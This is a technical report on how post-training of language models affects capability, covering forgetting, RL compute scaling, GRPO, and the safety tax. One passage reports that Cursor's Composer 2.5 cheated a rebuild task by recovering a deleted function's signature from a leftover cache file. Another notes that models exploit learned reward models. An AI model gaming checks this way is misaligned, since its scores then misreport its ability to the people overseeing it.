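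One of their results fits poorly with the KL account. When they ran SFT on the original model's own correct answers, the models still forgot a great deal, even though Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this target is the closest possible solution. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. A close target is evidently not enough if training overshoots it. Consistent with this, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but it also reduced performance on the new task.

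Neither study used human preferences as the reward, so their result may not carry over to training that does. InstructGPT's PPO training was also on-policy, yet the model lost 18 points on SQuADv2. Part of that loss may come from the earlier training on demonstrations. The kind of reward may matter too. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't push the model to change once its answers are correct, whereas a reward model can nearly always score a slightly different answer slightly higher.

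DPO has even less protection against forgetting, because it usually trains on stored answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a similar method, on stored pairs of correct and incorrect answers, it caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

### Newer remedies

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to limit the damage at its source, by changing either the training steps or the data.

In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) borrowed a safeguard from PPO. Their method compares each token's current probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the probability has risen by more than a set proportion, 28% in their main experiments, that token stops contributing to the update. They refresh the copy as training goes on, so the model can still change a lot, but only gradually.

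They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Ordinary SFT raised its average mathematics score from 38.0 to 48.0 but lowered its IFEval score from 73.9 to 54.4. The proximal version reached 47.0 in mathematics and kept 73.0 on IFEval. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT barely helped, raising the IFEval score only to 55.4. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics did not reverse the loss either, and the SFT model still scored only 53.9 on IFEval. The proximal version also lost its protective effect if training began with a short phase of ordinary SFT, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that the first steps can cause most of the loss.

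Sun and colleagues change the direction of each update instead of its size. Their method uses a few hundred examples of general tasks to work out which changes to the weights would affect performance on them. It then removes that part from each safety update:

new update = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the original safety update and the columns of U are the directions to protect. The guarantee holds only for small steps and only for the skills the examples represent, so the method recalculates the directions every few steps.

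After SFT and DPO on safety data, this method recovered 14 of the 24 IFEval points that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had lost. The StrongReject score fell from 99.87 to 94.48, a much smaller drop than with averaging. In a separate SFT run, training with this method took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and 4 hours 5 minutes for SFT with general data mixed in.

The scores on individual tests are better evidence that the method preserves skills than the headline average is. Sun and colleagues report that the method raised the Llama model's average gain across ten tests from 19.74% to 32.98%. These figures average relative changes, so a rise from 1.90% to 3.28% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, counts as a 73% gain. Without SimpleQA, the average would be about 31% for ordinary training and 29% for the new method, because ordinary training made larger gains on one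 of the safety tests.

Kim and colleagues keep the training method the same but filter out pairs in which the original model already strongly favors one answer, pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, and pairs whose vocabulary closely resembles that of general tasks. The first two features predicted forgetting well. When they divided the data into fifths by how strongly the model favored one answer, training on the lowest fifth reduced general capability by 0.08 points, and training on the highest reduced it by 3.48.

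Training on the full harmlessness dataset had lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 5.42 points. Training on the best 5% of pairs lowered it by only 0.93, and training on a random 5% lowered it by 1.08, so nearly all of the improvement came from using less data. Selecting the best pairs mattered more for alignment. The share of test pairs on which the model favored the preferred answer rose by 10.8 points with the best 5%, 7.0 with the random 5%, and 8.7 with the full dataset.

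### What large developers are known to use

PPO-ptx has the strongest record of use by a large developer. OpenAI used it for the InstructGPT models it offered to customers in 2022, but whether it kept the method for GPT-4 is unknown.

Large developers also use a great deal of on-policy reinforcement learning, but mainly to improve reasoning and coding. Any protection it gives older skills is a side effect. The experiments on forgetting used language models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether the pattern holds at the scale of leading models.

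The evidence for the other remedies also comes from small models. Lin and colleagues tested averaging on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues tested their projection method on models with 0.5 to 8 billion, and the main tests of proximal SFT and preference-data selection used models with 7 or 8 billion. Large developers may need some of these methods less, since they can replay their own pretraining data.

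## How did post-training become a main source of capability gains?

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, post-training used far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, together about 1.8% of the pretraining compute.

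OpenAI already considered RLHF a good use of resources, having concluded that it did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. But OpenAI based that conclusion on people's ratings of answers, and the same training had lowered scores in reading and translation. To raise capability scores with much more post-training, developers needed a reward that stayed reliable through longer training. They found one by using problems whose answers a computer can check.

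### From 2% of pretraining compute to more than 100%

Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training. Epoch AI argues that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It also required much less additional compute, because post-training started at about 1% of the total.

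OpenAI's 2025 releases show the effect. Each earlier generation of GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue this trend. Instead, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, to widespread disappointment, and then GPT-5 in August, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

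Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of a model built with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With new post-training methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that model's performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that competition left too little time. Post-training requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers, which takes more compute when the model is larger. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and data. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop.

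Other developers say their reinforcement learning now uses as much compute as pretraining, or more. xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute used previously. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5×10^26 operations, roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's pretraining. xAI gave no separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so "at pretraining scale" could mean an equal amount of compute or just a comparable one.

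Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has gone further. Digital Applied, a digital agency, reports that Cursor's Composer 1.5 model received 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1, and that its post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that 85% of the compute went to Cursor's own reinforcement learning and other post-training. If the remaining 15% was all pretraining, post-training used almost six times as much compute. But Cursor also continued pretraining the model on its own data, and it is unclear whether the 85% includes that work.

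Post-training compute can't keep growing this fast, because it is no longer a small part of the budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase adds only 9% to total compute. The second adds 82%, and the third multiplies the total by 5.5. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the growth rate at that time to last not much more than a year.

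### One step of training with verifiable rewards

Most of this new compute goes into RLVR, often with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative of it. At each step, the model writes several answers to a problem and an automatic check gives each one a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then works out each answer's "advantage", which is how much better it did than the rest of its group:

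A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. Correct answers get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65.

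If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that Cursor's model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it well enough to pass the original tests.

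Dividing by the standard deviation can cause trouble when the reward includes more than correctness. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but one loses 0.01 for a minor style fault. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer in the group. Cursor left out the division for this reason, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

The reward also gives little information about which part of an answer was good. Every token in a correct answer gets the same advantage, including those in any mistakes the model made. This matters most for agents, whose attempts at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool and then carries on successfully. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a short hint at the point of the error, recorded how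 the hint changed the model's probabilities, and trained the model to reproduce that change without the hint.

RLVR with GRPO needs only two of the four models that RLHF with PPO keeps loaded, because the automatic check replaces the reward model and the group's average reward replaces the model that estimates future reward.

The greater advantage is that developers can run it for longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because language models tend to exploit them during large-scale training. For the same reason, the company used preference-based rewards for general questions only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

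Models can cheat automatic checks too. On one task that required rebuilding a deleted feature, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools. When a model earns a higher reward this way, the gain reflects a flaw in the task rather than better programming.

### A base model trained only on checked answers

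DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives the clearest evidence that RLVR can raise scores without human feedback. DeepSeek trained it without SFT, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

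On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, its accuracy reached 86.7%. The reinforcement learning used only about 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, a share slightly larger than that of InstructGPT's post-training.

Some of the gain probably came from learning the format. Solved examples in the prompt would normally correct for this, but they might have disadvantaged the trained model. Guo and colleagues found that examples consistently lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed. But format probably doesn't explain most of a 62-point rise on problems this hard.

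The model's answers also grew steadily longer. By the end it was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning, checking its work and trying other approaches, though nobody had shown it examples of this. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the limit. Answer length and accuracy both jumped at that point.

DeepSeek set the coefficient of the KL penalty to 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's setting for InstructGPT, and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how quickly the model changed, but not how far it could eventually move from the base model.

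R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, its output was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and preference rewards to R1's training to fix these problems.

Pretraining also contributed to the result. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these deliberately. Guo and colleagues suggest that this training enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Researchers separately dispute whether this kind of selection creates new ability or only elicits ability the model already had.

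### The same base model, trained harder

Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 were built on the same base model, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of post-training. The table gives their scores in Cursor's own test setup, along with those of Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, the model from the Chinese company Moonshot on which Cursor built Composer 2.

| Test | Composer 1 | Composer 1.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
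|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 38.0 | 44.2 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 56.9 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 40.0 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 61.7 |

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' working sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported problems in public code, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can complete tasks from a command line.

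Composer 1.5 beat Composer 1 by between 6 and 9 points on each test. It received 20 times as much reinforcement learning, so the gain was roughly 5 to 7 points for each tenfold increase. The extra compute may not explain all of the gain, because Composer 1.5 also learned to summarize its progress when a task outgrew the amount of text it could handle at once, which probably helped with long tasks.

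Composer 2's gains over Kimi K2.5 are larger but harder to attribute. Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large amount of code and then applied reinforcement learning, and the published scores don't separate the effects of the two. The size of the gain also depends on whose score for Kimi K2.5 is used. Moonshot reported 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would reduce Composer 2's lead from 8.6 points to 0.7. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's figure of 50.8 still leaves a lead of almost 11 points. The largest gain, 25 points, was on Cursor's own benchmark, run in the same software environment that Cursor used for training.

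Cognition, which also makes coding agents, reports a smaller gain from a larger increase in compute. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built on the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5, after changes to the training system made about 100 times as much compute available. An early version scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software engineering. Cognition had also added training tasks and improved its data, so the gain can't be attributed to compute alone here either.

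SWE-1.6 also thought for longer and took more turns, especially on hard problems. The researchers found that it overthought and checked its own work too much, and that its heavy use of terminal commands annoyed users who had to approve each one. The benchmark score doesn't reflect these drawbacks.

### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning?

The main objection to crediting training with the gains is that they depend largely on longer answers. In *How well does RL scale*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by enabling models to make good use of longer chains of thought, and that it also improves answers of a fixed length, but not enough to drive progress in AI. Developers pay for training once, but they or their customers pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

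Ord used Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. He took Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and assumed that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its starting point. For each test, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote and extended the trend back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the older model's score and the trend at that length is the gain from training. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

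| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, competition mathematics | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older model, which made it up to 30 times as expensive to run. Ord cautions that the straight trend line exaggerates how much of the gain on the mock AIME came from longer reasoning, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. He still expects longer reasoning to account for most of that gain with a curved line.

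Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute about half the gain to training. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode turned off, and treated the difference as the effect of training. But even with thinking off, the newer model's visible reasoning was about twice as long as the older model's. Ho and Berg acknowledged this problem, and Ord's method corrects for it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they concluded more broadly that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, at least on some benchmarks.

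Ord's split is more useful for locating the cost than for explaining the gain. A model without the training would not necessarily have improved by 28 points by writing 30 times as much, and Ord himself says that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the extra length productively. Both parts of the gain could therefore depend on post-training, but only the smaller part gives users a better answer at the same price.

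Longer responses make the alignment tax harder to measure. Scores from before and after training are not directly comparable if the trained model writes 30 times as much. The model could lose some ability at a given response length and still score higher because it reasons for longer.

Ord's evidence also comes from one pair of models, and he had to guess how they were related. If Anthropic made other improvements between the two, the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length would be even smaller, which would strengthen his argument. But the results may not apply to other companies' models or to later ones, and Ord says the more important test would compare successive generations of reasoning models.

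Some later models use fewer tokens to reason. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman calling GPT-5.5 a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had also retrained the underlying model. Cursor's training of Composer 2 is more direct evidence that training can control length. Cursor penalized the model for using more tokens and tool calls. The penalty rose fastest over the first few, so that the model would finish easy tasks quickly but keep working on hard ones. Composer 2's attempts at CursorBench tasks were about as long as those of competing models with similar scores.

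Ord expects the returns from training to shrink. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, Composer 1.5's twentyfold increase improved the model about as much as letting it reason 4.5 times as long. Developers could make such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget, but they soon won't be able to.

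Ord also believed that pretraining growth had stalled, so most future gains would have to come from longer reasoning. One reader replied that GPT-4.5's modest improvement did not show that pretraining had stopped working, because the model had used closer to 10 times GPT-4's compute than 100 times. The reader accepted Ord's view of reinforcement learning but thought it gave a one-time boost and that larger pretraining runs were still to come.

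Dividing the credit across the whole industry is harder still. In early 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed estimates of "software progress", the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between twofold and 50-fold. None of the estimates fully captured improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute it uses. Ho also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms, and better data could make either stage of training look more effective.

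### Pretraining gains resume

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger training runs once it worked out how to scale post-training further. There were signs of this by 2026. SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reported a new base model that April. *My picture of the present in AI*, on LessWrong, gives an outside estimate that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos are plausibly the first models large enough to make full use of 10^27 operations of pretraining. GPT-5 would have needed that much to stay on the old trend.

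Cursor is moving in the same direction. After building two generations of Composer on Kimi K2.5, it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

One reason to return to pretraining is that it makes reinforcement learning more effective. Before training Composer 2, Cursor continued pretraining a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, for three different lengths of time. It then gave all three versions the same short round of supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better beforehand earned higher rewards afterwards.

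Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the relationship in more detail using chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the more puzzles it tended to solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

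The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total budget. When the budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because a weak model gained little from reinforcement learning. As the budget grew, more pretraining brought smaller improvements, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. These percentages come from small chess models, so they are a poor guide to how a leading laboratory should divide its budget. But they do suggest why post-training could grow so quickly after 2024. By then, developers had strong pretrained models that had received very little reinforcement learning.

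## How much of the gain is due to human feedback?

Most developers publish scores only for the finished model, so outsiders can't tell which stage of post-training produced a gain or hid a loss. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, releases its models after every stage, along with the training data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same three stages applied to base models Ai2 pretrained itself.

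These checkpoints help show whether preference training no longer lowers scores, or still lowers them but later training makes up the loss.

### Scores after each stage

Olmo 3 comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before answering. The table gives scores for both, and for Tülu 3, on tests of knowledge (MMLU), competition mathematics (MATH), Python programming (HumanEval+) and instruction following (IFEval).

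| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Change from DPO | Change from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, MMLU | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 | +4.4 | −0.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B, MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | +8.6 | +0.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B, HumanEval+ | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, IFEval | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | +2.9 | −1.0 |
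| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | +12.2 | +6.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, HumanEval+ | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 | +4.9 | +1.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, HumanEval+ | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.5 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
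| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 | −3.3 | +13.2 |

The code scores can be compared only within each project, because Lambert and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passed, while the Olmo 3 figures are the average success rate of single attempts.

DPO raised nine of the 12 scores and lowered three, only one of them by more than half a point. By contrast, GPT-3's scores on reading, common sense and translation fell when OpenAI trained it with RLHF.

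Of the two later stages, DPO and RLVR, RLVR contributed a larger share of the gain in 2025 than in 2024. Across ten capability tests for Tülu 3 70B, DPO added about 2.5 points on average and RLVR added 0.1. Across 18 such tests for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, DPO added 8.9 points and RLVR added 5.9. Across 15 tests for the Think version, DPO added 1.6 points and RLVR added 4.7. Ai2 ran RLVR on the Think model for 2,300 steps and stopped because it ran out of compute, while scores were still rising.

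These averages leave out safety tests and AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges chat answers. Lambert and colleagues report that DPO raised Tülu 3 70B's published overall average by 3.6 points, but more than half of that came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 26.3 to 49.6. Another language model had also chosen the preferred answers for the DPO data, so this gain reflects the style such judges like more than it reflects ability.

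The Instruct model's large gains in mathematics restored performance that had been lost earlier in training. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it scored 8.2 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after RLVR. But Ai2 had started this model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which scored 66.2. Training the model to answer briefly had removed most of that performance. DPO and RLVR then added about 50 points, which left the final model about eight points below the checkpoint it started from.

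The results in the RLVR column also reflect scoring by a language model, not just automatic checks. About a fifth of the prompts in the Think model's reinforcement learning were general chat, and Qwen3 32B scored the answers to those.

### What preference training does alone

DPO came before RLVR in both recipes, so it could have made easy gains that RLVR would otherwise have made. Ai2 tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Think model by skipping stages. The model averaged 70.1 on ten tests after SFT. Adding DPO alone raised the average to 72.7, adding RLVR alone raised it to 71.9, and adding both raised it to 74.1, so each stage contributed something the other did not. Ai2 evaluated each version only once, so the 0.8-point gap between DPO and RLVR is less certain than the finding that both helped.

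DPO improved a model using answers that were no longer useful for it to imitate. The preferred answers in the Think model's data came from Qwen3 32B. When Ai2 continued SFT on those answers, an early 7-billion-parameter model got worse on all ten tests, and its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a much worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, instead raised the average to 72.9. The model evidently learned something from comparing good and bad answers that it did not learn from the good answers alone.

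This also explains why one attempted improvement failed. For the Instruct model, Ai2 updated an older method in which several models answer a prompt and GPT picks the better answers. Ai2 used a stronger judge and stronger models, but the average score was no better than with the old data (55.4, against 55.5). The answers were now all good, so they differed little in quality. Ai2 raised the average to 57.4 by including answers from weak models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one. Combining these pairs with pairs from a large and a small Qwen model raised it to 60.4.

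DPO most clearly hurt the models' ability to follow precise instructions. IFEval scores fell by 2.0 points in the 7-billion-parameter Think model and 3.3 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Repeated runs typically varied by about 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain both drops, although another table in *Olmo 3* puts the larger model's drop at only 1.4. Scores also fell on IFBench, which uses kinds of instructions that the model had not trained on. RLVR more than reversed these losses because it rewarded the model directly for obeying checkable instructions. Later training therefore outweighed the tax from preference training, though this is evidence from only one skill.

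In Tülu 3, models of different sizes lost points on different tests. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 2.8 points on HumanEval+, and the 405-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 on MATH before RLVR added 7.4. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 2.3 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 3.1 on DROP, and RLVR recovered only 0.2 points of each loss. DROP is the only test in Ai2's main Tülu 3 suite that also appeared in the table of GPT-3's losses, though the smallest Tülu 3 model improved on it by 1.2 points.

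RLVR can also make a model worse at some tasks. It lowered Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's AlpacaEval score by 9.9 points and its PopQA score by 3.5. When Ai2 ran reinforcement learning on instruction following alone, chat quality fell as IFEval scores rose. Mixing in other kinds of tasks prevented the drop.

One reason to be careful with all these results is that Ai2 tuned its recipes to do well on the tests. Lambert and colleagues chose the mixture of preference data with the highest average score on their development suite. For Olmo 3, Ai2 also varied the learning rate and the amount of preference data, because it had found that scores on AlpacaEval and a logic-puzzle test stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and could then fall. A developer who picks checkpoints this way will discard most versions with a visible tax. The results therefore show that preference training can raise capability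 scores, but not that it does so by default.

### Comparisons made by models

Neither recipe's preference data came from people comparing answers. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected four answers to each prompt from a pool of models. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer the rejected one. This produced 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

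Ai2 built the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think without a judge. It assumed that Qwen3 32B's answer was better than Qwen3 0.6B's and marked it as preferred in all 200,000 pairs. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 260,000 prompts, with a mixture of such pairs and pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

This is preference training, but it is hardly human feedback as practiced in 2022, when OpenAI's contractors read and ranked answers themselves. People influenced the newer models less directly. They wrote many of the prompts, and GPT-4o had presumably learned some of its standards from human ratings. Ai2's researchers also tried out candidate models by hand, in what they called "vibe tests", and used the results to help decide which ones to keep.

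Those tests led to a small alignment tax that later reversed. Preferred answers in the Instruct data tended to be longer, which taught the model to be wordy, so Ai2 removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The model became more concise and scored lower in mathematics, but the researchers almost always liked it better. After reinforcement learning, it also scored higher than a model trained without the limit. Ai2 guesses that a concise model made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer in the smaller model's training.

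The stage data are therefore good evidence that post-training as a whole can raise capability scores, at least from the SFT checkpoint onwards. They don't show how much SFT itself lowered scores, because Ai2 tested the base models under different conditions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RLVR directly from a base model, provides part of the missing base-model comparison for mathematics.

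In these recipes, preference training no longer lowers scores on average, though there are exceptions such as instruction following. This doesn't show that the tax of RLHF has reversed, because Ai2 changed the source of the comparisons, the algorithm and the purpose of the training, which was now partly to improve reasoning. Kim and colleagues did use human judgments, and their DPO training still lowered scores. The leading laboratories may use much more human feedback than Ai2, but they don't publish the checkpoints needed to measure what it contributes.

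### Safety training on reasoning models

Better test scores didn't always come with safer behavior. Tülu 3 70B's average on six safety tests fell from 94.4 after SFT to 89.0 after DPO and 88.3 after RLVR. Researchers have also studied the opposite trade, in which safety training makes a model worse at reasoning, a loss they often call the "safety tax".

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. They ran SFT with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, each response was a short, fixed piece of thinking followed by a refusal. In the other, sampled from SafeChain, the responses included long reasoning before the answer. The table shows the results for one model, s1.1-32B, with reasoning accuracy averaged over two mathematics tests and GPQA.

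| Version of the model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the model had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. Any refusal counts as harmless under this measure, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

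On GPQA, the other two models lost about 15 points each after DirectRefusal. The DeepSeek model lost only one point after SafeChain, perhaps because the dataset's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled its own. But the rate of its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA after SafeChain and became no safer.

Later studies found much smaller losses. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that restricting the size of the update kept reasoning close to its original level while making models about as safe as full training did. LoRA freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them:

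W_new = W + BA

Here W is a frozen matrix of weights, and B and A are much thinner matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary training can change 25 million numbers independently. A rank-1 correction, in which B is a single column and A is a single row, has only 10,000 numbers to train. Rank 1 was enough for the best balance of safety and reasoning. So learning when to refuse may require only a simple change, while a larger update leaves more room for damage to other skills.

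In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on safety problems mixed with mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. They first ran SFT on just 100 safety prompts to teach the model to assess a request before answering. GPT-4o then graded whether the model's reasoning assessed the danger, whether the response was harmless, whether the reasoning and answer agreed, and whether the answer offered safe help. As in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, the method alters safety updates that would interfere with other skills, but it does so only when the safety update points against the reasoning update, and it removes only the conflicting part.

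The average score on five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety average rose from 44.0 to 92.8. Some individual skills still got worse. For example, the same model lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, but they published no mathematics or coding scores for it, so the effect on its reasoning is largely unknown.

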